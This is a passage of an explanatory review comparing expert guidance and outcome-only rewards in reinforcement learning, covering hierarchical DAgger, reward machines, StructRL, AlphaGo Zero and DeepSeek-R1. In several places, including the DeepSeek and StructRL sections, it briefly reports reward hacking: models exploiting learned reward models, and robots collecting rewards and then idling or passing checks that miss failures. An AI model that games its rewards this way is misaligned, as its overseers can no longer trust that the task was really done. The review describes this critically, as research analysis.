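4. Let the meta-controller pick a sub-task and the sub-policy carry it out, record both, and repeat until the attempt ends (lines 6 to 12).
5. Ask the expert to inspect the full attempt. If it succeeded, go straight to step 10 (line 13).
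6. If it failed, ask the expert to name the right sub-task at every point where the meta-controller made a choice (line 14).
7. Go through the agent's sub-tasks in order, for as long as its choices match the expert's, and ask the expert to inspect each one (lines 15 and 16).
8. When a sub-task fails its inspection, ask the expert to label its moves, add them to that sub-task's dataset, and stop inspecting (lines 17 and 18).
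9. Add the expert's choices of sub-task to the meta-controller's dataset (line 19).
10. Retrain the sub-policies and the meta-controller, and return to step 3 (lines 20 and 21).

Suppose the robot chooses the right sub-tasks but fails at the fifth, gripping the parcel. The expert inspects the errand, names ten sub-tasks, inspects five of them and labels the ten moves at the reception desk, which takes 26 units of effort in total. Labelling and inspecting the full attempt would take 101. The expert gives no advice about the later moves because there is little point in teaching the robot to ride the lift without a parcel.

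If the first two sub-tasks pass inspection but the robot instead chooses the wrong sub-task at its third decision, the expert labels no moves. When the expert labels moves, it is for states that the robot itself reached, as in flat DAgger.

### The cost bounds

Le and colleagues proved upper limits on the expert's total effort under simplifying assumptions. The possible meta-controllers and sub-policies are finite in number and include the expert's own. The agent learns by the halving algorithm, which keeps every candidate policy that has agreed with the expert so far and follows the majority. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so an agent that starts with a million candidates makes at most about 20 mistakes.

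Let m be the maximum number of mistakes by the meta-controller, p the maximum by each sub-policy, and k the number of different sub-tasks. Each attempt has B sub-tasks of h steps. Every failed attempt reveals at least one mistake, so there can be at most m + kp of them. Over T attempts, with labels costing their length and inspections costing one:

guided cost ≤ T + (m + kp) × 2B + kp × h

flat cost ≤ T + (m + kp) × Bh

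The T in both formulas is the cost of inspecting every full attempt. The 2B is for naming and inspecting the sub-tasks after a failure, and the last term in the first formula is for labelling moves. Without the full inspections that both methods need, the ratio of the two limits is at most:

(2B + h) / Bh

For the errand, this is (20 + 10)/100, or 30%. If m and p are both 20, there are at most 220 failed attempts, and the limits are 6,400 for guided learning and 22,000 for flat learning.

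The result depends on how the expert divides the task. Two sub-tasks of 50 steps would give 54%. Fifty sub-tasks of two steps would give 102%, because the expert would spend as much effort naming and inspecting sub-tasks as labelling moves. The saving is greatest when the number of sub-tasks is similar to the number of steps in each, and it grows with the length of the task. For 10,000 steps divided into 100 sub-tasks of 100 steps, the figure is 3%.

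However, this calculation compares upper limits on the expert's time, not the time actually spent. A flat learner may make far fewer mistakes than its limit allows, so the 30% doesn't prove that guided learning would save 70% of the expert's time on a real errand. The analysis also assumes that an attempt succeeds whenever the agent chooses the right sub-tasks and passes every inspection. But a robot that crushes the parcel on the way back to the lift still passes because it reaches the lift, so the errand fails without a failed sub-task for the expert to correct.

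### Learning the sub-tasks from reward

Guided DAgger still needs someone who can label moves when a sub-task fails. In a second version, the expert only names sub-tasks and inspects full attempts, and each sub-policy learns by Q-learning. Its reward at each step is:

- 1 if it has completed the sub-task
- −1 if the sub-task has ended without success
- −κ otherwise, where κ is a small penalty that encourages it to finish quickly.

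The rewards for completing sub-tasks are intermediate rewards, but the robot can't accumulate them by going in and out of a door. A sub-policy stops running when it succeeds, and the meta-controller learns to copy the expert's choices rather than to collect rewards.

The expert's choices also determine which experience the sub-policies learn from. The software keeps all the experience from a successful attempt, but only the experience up to the first wrong choice of sub-task from a failed one. Without this filter, much of the early training of the sub-policy for opening the office door would be on attempts in which the robot had no parcel.

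### A maze and a video game

Le and colleagues first tested their methods on 2,000 computer-generated mazes, half for training and half for testing. Each maze was a four-by-four grid of rooms, with lava to avoid and a route of at least 40 steps to the target. The agent saw the maze from above and had 100 steps to finish. The sub-tasks were to move to the next room north, south, east or west, and to go to the target. A program that calculated the best routes acted as the expert.

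Guided DAgger and hierarchical cloning did better than their flat versions. Guided DAgger approached 100% success in fewer than 1,000 attempts, with only a fraction of the move labels that flat DAgger used. It used most of these labels early, and mainly needed sub-task names once its sub-policies worked. This supports the theory's prediction that inspections save labelling, but a program supplied the labels, so nobody spent time on them, and the figures for labelling effort use the same assumptions as the theory.

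The Q-learning version needed more sub-task labels than either guided DAgger or hierarchical cloning, because its sub-policies learned slowly and the full attempts kept failing. It therefore makes sense mainly when move labels are unavailable or hard to get. But it did much better than h-DQN (Kulkarni and colleagues, 2016), an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning at both levels. On the full mazes, h-DQN never earned a positive reward. Even when the researchers carried out the first half of the best route for it, its success rate levelled off at about 30%.

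The second experiment used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The researchers attempted only its first room, which takes more than 200 moves, and divided it into four sub-tasks: go to the bottom of the right-hand stairs, fetch the key, return to the stairs and open the door. They also wrote the success tests by hand. Each test checked a small rectangle of the screen and counted the sub-task as complete if at least 30% of its pixels changed. Both the Q-learning version and h-DQN had these tests.

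In 100 runs of up to 4 million frames, the Q-learning version learned the first two sub-tasks 89 times and the first three 81 times. Almost half of the runs did not finish learning the fourth, which was the longest. h-DQN never mastered fetching the key, even in a simplified problem with only the first two sub-tasks.

This is strong evidence that the order of the sub-tasks is useful information. It also supports the claim that experts need not be able to perform the task, because anyone who understands the room can list the four sub-tasks without playing the game well. The expert only has to write the list once, and software can then supply the labels, which matters because six of the runs used more than 20,000 sub-task labels each. But the order was fixed, so the expert had solved the meta-controller's entire problem in advance. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work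 in later rooms, or in a real office, where software can't check a rectangle of pixels to tell whether the robot has gripped the parcel.

### Advice as the agent acts

An expert can also name sub-tasks while the agent practises and stop once it has learned. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) trains agents this way in three phases. First, the agent learns to follow a coach's advice on easy tasks and is rewarded for doing so. Next, a coach guides it through a new task, and the designers use behaviour cloning to train a policy on the successful attempts with the advice removed. Finally, the agent performs the task alone.

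A coach's advice to an agent can be a single move, a point to head for, or a sub-goal in words, such as "open the blue door". An agent that already understands simple advice can quickly learn to follow more abstract advice. The coach guides it through some tasks with simple advice, and the designers then train it to make the same moves when given the abstract advice instead.

In simple mazes, the best kind of advice was a point to head for, relative to the agent's position. It needed about an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as much as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These figures include the supervision used to teach the agent to understand the advice, which the savings made up for after four new mazes. But Watkins and colleagues counted every piece of supervision as one unit, whether it was a waypoint or an automatic reward, and a person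 would not find these equally demanding.

Their trials with people were very small, with two or three runs per condition and researchers from their own university as coaches. In a grid world with objects and doors, the advised agents did slightly worse on average than agents trained on demonstrations after 30 minutes of human time. For a simulated four-legged robot, which nobody could steer by hand, 30 minutes of coaching worked about as well as reinforcement learning with 3,000 more units of supervision. Advocates recommend the approach for this kind of task, but two runs are too few to establish a general advantage.

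### Naming sub-tasks without defining them

The methods above need someone to recognise when each sub-task is finished. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, removed even this requirement. A policy sketch is a list of names for the steps of a task. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives two examples from their crafting game, which resembles Minecraft:

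- make planks: get wood, use workbench
- make sticks: get wood, use toolshed.

The agent receives no explanation of what "get wood" means and no reward for doing it, only the information that both tasks begin with the same sub-policy. Each sub-policy can choose an ordinary move or a STOP action, which passes control to the next sub-policy on the list. Unlike standard options, these sub-policies have no starting condition, so the agent can call them anywhere.

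Suppose a beginner gets wood in one attempt in 1,000, and then uses the right workbench or toolshed in one of every 100 attempts that get wood. It needs about 100,000 attempts to make its first planks. Once it has learned to get wood reliably, it needs only about 100 attempts to make its first sticks. The agent can reuse what it learned on one task in the other because both tasks use the same name for the sub-task of getting wood.

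Andreas and colleagues train the parameters w_b of each sub-policy b with a version of REINFORCE:

w_b ← w_b + α (q − c(s)) ∇ ln π_b(a|s)

Here q is the return that followed the move, and c(s) is the return the agent expects from state s in the current task. Each task needs its own estimate c, because having wood may be worth more when the agent is making planks than when it is making sticks. Training starts with the shortest sketches and adds longer ones once the agent does well on every task so far. Until then, the agent practises most on the tasks with the lowest rewards.

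Andreas and colleagues tested the method on the crafting game, mazes with keys and locked doors, and a four-legged robot walking along a winding cliff. They rewarded agents only for completing the whole task. On tasks with four or five named steps, an agent starting from random behaviour practically never found the reward without sketches. Agents learned much better with sketches than with methods that try to discover useful sub-policies unaided. Andreas and colleagues conclude that simple names, which non-experts can easily supply, can provide many of the benefits of more detailed supervision.

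However, nothing forces a sub-policy to do what its name suggests. If the robot trains on a single errand whose ten steps all have different names, it could learn to pick up the parcel during "reach reception" and stand still during "pick up the parcel", and still earn its reward. Names become meaningful only when several tasks use them in different combinations. An expert with only one task to teach would do better to define when each step ends.

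### Reward machines

A reward machine specifies when each stage of a task ends and what earns a reward, but leaves the agent to decide how to complete each stage. It is a diagram of states connected by arrows, each of which carries a reward. Events in the environment move the machine from one state to another. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 and developed it further in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020).

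The main example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The task needs three states: no coffee, carrying coffee and finished.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot reaches the office without breaking a decoration | Finished | 1 |
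| Carrying coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | Finished | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays in the same state and pays nothing.

Reaching the office earns a reward only if the robot collected the coffee earlier, so the reward depends on the machine's state as well as the robot's location. If the agent treats the two together as its state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process and standard learning methods apply.

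Designers normally write a reward function as a program but show the agent only its output. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide the program. An agent that can read the reward machine can learn a separate sub-policy for each stage, or use the machine to generate shaping rewards. It can also learn from what would have happened in a different stage. If the robot enters the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but the diagram shows that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee. The agent can update its estimates for both cases, so it may learn the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

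Reward machines can describe sequences, loops and conditions, but they can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room. The designer also has to provide software that detects the events. This is easy on a grid where every location has a known label, but on a real robot it may be the hardest part.

### Sub-tasks for robot arms

*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which are large robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The models had already learned from human demonstrations but still often failed on long kitchen tasks in simulation.

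In this case a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, stood in for the expert and divided each instruction into sub-tasks. For packing a lunch, the robot opens the box, adds the chicken and the apple in either order, and closes the box. Fixed rules then matched each sub-task to a test that the simulator could run. The robot earns a reward for each sub-task only once, and only after completing every sub-task that must come before it, so it earns nothing for closing an empty box. This scheme works like a reward machine whose state is the set of completed sub-tasks.

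The size of each reward depends on speed:

reward = β / (1 + T/T_d)

T is the time since the previous rewarded sub-task, and T_d is the sub-task's average time in the demonstrations. A robot that matches the demonstrators' pace earns β/2. Completing the whole task earns a further reward of 2.

On 16 kitchen tasks, the model GR00T-N1.5 succeeded in 38.6% of attempts after learning from demonstrations alone. StructRL raised this to 49.1%, compared with 41.5% for the best of three other reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of practice. For a second model, π0.5, the corresponding figures were 45.8% and 41.9%. Most of GR00T's benefit came from rewarding partial success. When Yin and colleagues added the components one at a time, a fixed reward for each completed sub-task raised its success rate from 41.3% to 47.4%. Adjusting for speed added 0.5 points, and enforcing the order of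 sub-tasks added 1.3.

They also varied β while keeping the final reward at 2. The middle column of the table shows what a robot would earn from sub-tasks if it completed them at the demonstrators' pace, given the average of 2.4 sub-tasks per task.

| β | Total from sub-tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 40.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 49.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.19 | 49.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.38 | 46.5% |

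The smallest reward made almost no difference, and success fell when the sub-tasks were worth more than finishing. The number of sub-tasks had a larger effect. With none, the success rate was 40.2%. One per task raised it to 45.9% and five to 50.4%, but 52 lowered it to 37.6%. At the demonstrators' pace, the total reward for 52 sub-tasks would be about 16, eight times the reward for finishing. In a separate test with 14 sub-tasks, capping the total reward raised success from 44.1% to 47.7%, so the excessive total explains part of the decline. Earlier and less meaningful checkpoints seem to explain some of the rest.

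Unlike potential-based shaping, this scheme never takes back the reward for a sub-task, and some robots collected their rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. The scheme also relies on human demonstrations for the sub-task times as well as the starting policy. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstrators' times with equal shares of the time limit, success fell to 43.1%. They repeated the main evaluations three times with similar results, but this doesn't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. All the experiments were in simulation, where software can check directly whether the apple is in the box. A physical robot would have to judge this from its sensors.

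### When the expert divides the task badly

The most serious objection to specifying sub-tasks is that a programmer's hierarchy may make the optimal policy impossible to represent, as Dietterich (2000) acknowledges in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. He distinguishes between two weaker standards. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of any policy that fits the hierarchy, and recursively optimal if each sub-policy is the best for its own sub-task, given the sub-policies below it.

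Suppose the robot has the parcel and must return to the lift, and the designer has made "leave reception" a separate sub-task. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 15 from the lift, while the far door is 6 steps from the robot and 4 from the lift. If each step gives a reward of -1, the best sub-policy for leaving reception takes the near door. The resulting route is recursively optimal and takes 18 steps, whereas the hierarchically optimal route uses the far door and takes 10. There may also be a ramp that would get the robot upstairs faster, but a hierarchy that requires a lift ride excludes it.

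Dietterich's MAXQ method divides the value of choosing sub-task j within a larger task i into two parts:

Q(i, s, j) = V(j, s) + C(i, s, j)

V is the expected reward during the sub-task, and C is the expected reward for completing the larger task afterwards. For the near door, V is −3 and C is −15. The sub-policy for leaving reception maximises only V, so it ignores the long walk that follows. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* outlines a proof that the method converges to a recursively optimal policy, given suitable exploration. Dietterich accepts this weaker standard because it lets the agent learn each sub-task without considering where it will be used, and reuse it elsewhere.

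A designer can correct the choice of door by giving the sub-policy more information. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that MAXQ can achieve hierarchical optimality where it matters if the designer includes the relevant features of the state in the sub-task. If "leave reception" becomes "leave reception towards the lift", the robot can learn to use the far door, but it may have to learn a different sub-policy for each destination.

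Changing the reward can also help. Andreas and colleagues train every sub-policy on the return from the whole task, so a sub-policy that uses the near door is penalised for the extra steps that follow. But if several tasks share a sub-policy and its inputs don't identify the current task, it may learn a compromise between their destinations.

Neither change allows the robot to use the ramp. The designer could let the meta-controller choose single moves as well as options, since a single move is an option that ends after one step. This makes every route possible again but brings back much of the search that the options were meant to avoid. Reward machines work better if the expert describes only what the task requires. A machine with steps for collecting the parcel and delivering it, but not for taking the lift, leaves the robot free to find the ramp.

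Rewarding sub-tasks is less restrictive than building them into the policy, but it can still discourage shortcuts. Under StructRL's default settings, a robot that finished a typical task at the demonstrators' pace would earn a total reward of about 2.7, including 2 for the final result. A robot that found a way to skip the first sub-task would earn only 2, because it would also forfeit the rewards for any later sub-tasks that depend on the first. That is still more than a robot would earn by completing every sub-task but failing the overall task.

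Sub-tasks can be useful even if they rule out the best possible policy, because a learner without them often wouldn't find that policy anyway. In Montezuma's Revenge, flat reinforcement learning methods of the time often scored zero, so a division that led to a slightly roundabout route to the door would still have been a large improvement. This argument is weaker when a flat learner can eventually succeed. On two of Watkins and colleagues' mazes for the four-legged robot, ordinary reinforcement learning reached near-perfect success after a million units of supervision, while the advised agent learned much sooner but levelled off at a lower success rate.

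## The case for rewarding only the outcome

People who favour rewarding only the outcome think that experts' ideas about method help a learner at first but hold it back later. They think experts should say what counts as success and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. For example, making "ride the lift" one of the office robot's sub-tasks rules out the ramp. If the designer rewards only the delivery, the robot could learn to use the ramp even if the designer doesn't know it exists.

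### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the researchers who defined options. Sutton finds the same pattern repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which always helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that uses far more computing power.

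His explanation is that computing power looks roughly fixed over the few years of a research project, so adding human knowledge seems to be the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that methods that can use more of it win. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later, using learning from self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

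These examples don't all support rewarding only the outcome. Speech recognisers learn from recordings of people, and a cloned policy also improves with more data and computing. Sutton mainly objects to knowledge that people write into a system by hand, so his essay is a stronger argument against specifying sub-tasks than against collecting demonstrations. His argument also depends on cheaper computing allowing more practice. This is true of chess and other tasks that run in a simulator, but faster chips don't speed up practice that depends on a physical system, such as the office lift.

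### Why one reward might be enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the more ambitious claim that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness has to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they go and predict who is about to make a mess, so nobody needs to set a separate objective for each ability.

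Their main evidence comes from Go. Researchers had long studied openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and struggled to combine the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move of a game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all of these skills together, along with opening sequences new to human players.

Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how many attempts an agent will need. They also say that an agent with a very long or endless stream of experience cannot learn without intermediate feedback, so their hypothesis is not an argument for withholding reward until the end of every task. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues dispute the assumption that the reward can be a single number in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). To reward the office robot with a single number, someone must decide in advance how many prompt deliveries would make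 up for bruising a colleague.

The most recent version of the case, Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), concerns language models. It distinguishes rewards based on human "prejudgement" from rewards grounded in consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was good is reporting a consequence. The second reward is grounded even though a person supplies it. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits the agent, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Similarly, an agent that learned to reason from human writing of 300 years ago would think about physics in Newton's terms, and could only get beyond them by testing its ideas against the world.

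One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go programs are the classic test of whether human examples help. The AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the 2016 version 100 games to 0.

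AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a simpler search, which makes the score less informative. DeepMind's researchers therefore ran a second comparison, in which they trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. This is good evidence that practice beats imitation in Go. It doesn't show that imitation followed by practice would have been worse than practice alone, because the network trained on human moves never practised.

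Go is also an unusually favourable case for rewarding only the outcome. Self-play provides early wins, the rules determine who has won, and a computer can easily play millions of games.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language models have no opponent to supply early wins, but by 2025 they could already solve some hard problems, so they no longer needed one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on questions with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. Software checked maths answers against an answer key and ran the model's programs on test cases, and the model was rewarded for correct results. The only other reward was for marking off the reasoning from the final answer.

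DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used with rubrics, in groups of 16 answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and a share p of the group is correct, the advantages (leaving aside the reward for format) are:

correct answer: √((1 − p)/p)

wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If 15 are correct, each of them gets 0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.9. The algorithm therefore gives the most weight to a rare success on a hard question or a rare failure on an easy one.

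Each update then adjusts the policy to increase:

average over the group of min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

A is the answer's advantage, and ρ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, there is no further gain from making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one update. D is the KL divergence from a reference policy, and β sets the strength of that penalty. DeepSeek used a very small β, 0.001, and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty only weakly limited how far the model could move from its starting point.

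GRPO is attractive partly because it needs less memory and computation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training chatbots on preferences, needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. That prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reject what it has just written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF and Post-Training Book* describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning tasks. It also covers two later variants from other Chinese developers of open models, GSPO from Alibaba's Qwen team and CISPO from MiniMax. Both still compare answers within a group but limit each update differently.

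R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, in 10,400 steps of 512 each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. On the hardest questions in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The run used about 101,000 hours of processor time. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000, excluding the much larger cost of the original model.

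Nobody had told the model to check its work, but its answers grew longer and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so the model was evidently using the extra space.

### The demonstrations that came back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. Neither fault affected the reward for a correct answer, so training did nothing to remove them.

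To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek went back to the original model and trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. These were largely R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then alternated between practice and further examples. The table shows the scores in percent at each stage on AIME, CNMO (a Chinese mathematics competition) and IF-Eval (a test of following instructions).

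| Model | What the latest stage used | AIME | CNMO | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checks of answer and format | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1, first stage | Thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, second stage | Answer checks and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1, third stage | About 800,000 examples, a quarter of them not about reasoning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
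| R1, final | Answer checks and learned preference rewards | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

These results support both sides. The finished R1 follows instructions much better than R1-Zero, which had barely learned to do so from answer checks alone. But its score on the Chinese competition never returned to R1-Zero's level, and it did worse on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The first-stage model, which had only copied examples, scored 59.0% on AIME, far above the original 15.6%. A few thousand demonstrations were therefore very effective, although R1-Zero had to discover most of the solutions first.

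DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to judge either the steps or the results of reasoning. Its researchers had found that models exploit such rewards in large-scale training, and retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. They did use learned preference rewards for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. In a longer run, the preference reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that preference rewards were feasible at this point only because the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid.

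### Where the method stalls

If the model solves a certain question once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The model learns nothing from the other 98.4% of groups, except perhaps how to format its answers. On average, it must generate about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get one group with a success.

If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, 15% of groups are useful, and at 10% this rises to 81%. The share is also only 15% for a question that the model gets right 99% of the time. Training is most productive on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

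A model that answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts may get better at it by training on easier questions. R1-Zero mastered the easier levels of the MATH dataset early, while its accuracy on the hardest level kept rising. But this requires questions at every level of difficulty, and the office robot has only one errand. If it succeeds once in three trillion attempts before training, it will almost certainly never produce a group of attempts that includes a success.

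Slow or unreliable checks are another difficulty. DeepSeek did little outcome training on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and R1 solved 49.2% of problems on one benchmark of real software faults, against 42.0% for DeepSeek's earlier chat model. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because software could not easily check whether they were correct. AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing proofs in a formal language. For writing, which has no dependable check, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

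### Is the expert really absent?

One objection is that a model trained on human text has already learned from a vast number of demonstrations. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. Predicting the next word a person wrote is a form of behaviour cloning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained a lot of material on mathematics and programming, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

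This experience kept R1-Zero from stalling. If it had started with a 15.6% success rate on every training question, as it did on AIME, about 93% of its first groups of answers would still have contained a correct one. So R1-Zero shows that a developer can skip the expensive final stage of training on experts' worked solutions, but not that an agent can learn to reason without human examples.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to attempt something closer to that. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, investors announcing a stake in the company, describe a system that is to learn everything from its own experience, with "no pre-training". This is still a plan, so AlphaGo Zero remains the better evidence that an agent can start from nothing, though in a much simpler world.

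The other objection is that the checker is a form of expert supervision. Somebody had to write the 26,000 maths questions in DeepSeek's training data and work out their answers. For the programming problems, a language model wrote candidate test cases. DeepSeek used existing correct and incorrect solutions to decide which tests to keep, so programmers who had already solved the problems in effect helped to build the tests.

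Advocates can accept this, because they never proposed that people should supply nothing. An answer key also saves expert time, since software can apply it to millions of attempts without further help, whereas Lightman and colleagues needed nearly 1.1 million human judgements of steps. But the objection does show that much depends on how success is defined. A sensor on the desk will register a crushed parcel as a successful delivery, and an agent that practises millions of times has millions of chances to exploit anything the test doesn't check.

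Silver and Sutton propose addressing this by letting users guide the reward. If someone asks to get fitter, a neural network selects and combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This makes the definition of success easier to correct, but it also brings human judgement back into the reward. The network is also a learned reward model of the kind that DeepSeek avoided for reasoning.

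### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about what outcome training adds to a language model. Both sides can quote *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes novel reasoning capabilities emerging but also describes unlocking potential that the original model already had.

The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If the original model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raises its success rate to 90% makes the model much more useful to anyone who asks once, but the original model could already solve the problem given enough attempts. If the same training lowers the success rate on another problem from 1% to zero, the model has become more reliable but can solve fewer problems overall.

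Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks. In some cases, their trained model stayed ahead even when both models had many attempts, including on problems that the original model never solved.

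Large values of k can make the original model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. It is therefore important to check the reasoning as well as the answer, as Yue and colleagues did for some of the hardest problems, or to use tasks such as programming, where guessing rarely works.

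The two descriptions are also less distinct than the dispute implies. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it would succeed about one time in eight. Training would then have made the model able to solve problems that it could not solve in practice before, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

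AlphaGo Zero acquired nearly all of its skill from outcomes, so such training is not always limited to improving skills a model already has. The two 2025 results are compatible if short training runs mainly improve reliability, and longer runs on problems at the edge of a model's ability extend what it can do. That seems the most likely explanation, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that training length made the difference.

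## Which guidance saves most trials and most expert time

A recorded errand contains a hundred moves, while a sensor on the desk gives a single yes or no. The recording should therefore save the robot more attempts, but making it takes an expert five minutes at the joystick, and the sensor takes almost no expert time. A fair comparison has to consider both how much information each kind of guidance can provide and how much expert time it takes.

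### Bits per label and per minute

Information theory measures in bits how much a signal can convey. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and a choice among the robot's four moves carries 2. The table applies this to the errand, assuming that five sub-tasks are available at each of ten decisions and that the expert takes two seconds to name or check a sub-task. Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically took the four seconds listed for a comparison.

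| Guidance | Most it can carry | Expert time | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 100 moves | 200 bits | 5 minutes | 40 |
| Ten choices among five sub-tasks | 23 bits | 20 seconds | 70 |
| Ten pass-or-fail checks | 10 bits | 20 seconds | 30 |
| One comparison | 1 bit | 4 seconds | 15 |

These figures are upper limits, because they apply only when the robot can't predict the expert's moves at all. In a long corridor, the expert nearly always moves forward. If the robot can predict each move with 97% confidence, and the other three moves are equally likely, a move carries only 0.24 bits on average. The whole demonstration then carries 24 bits, or about 5 bits per minute.

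The same applies to checks. If a robot succeeds once in a million errands, checking the final result provides about 0.00002 bits per errand on average, or about 21 bits over a million errands. Mistakes reduce the information further. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 5% of their answers are wrong and a comparison provides at most 0.71 bits.

Some of the information in a demonstration is also useless to a robot delivering parcels, such as which of two equally good corridors the expert happened to take. With comparisons, the designers can pick pairs whose outcome they can't predict and whose answer would change what the robot does. A comparison can therefore be worth more per minute of expert time than a demonstration, even though it carries very little information. Expert time may also be cheaper for some kinds of guidance, since a receptionist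 can name sub-tasks but a demonstration needs someone who can steer the robot.

### Reading all feedback as choices

Counting bits doesn't show what the robot learns from them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a common interpretation in 2020, called reward-rational choice, which treats each piece of feedback as a choice that reveals something about the reward the expert has in mind. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write it as:

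P(c) ∝ exp(β R(ψ(c)))

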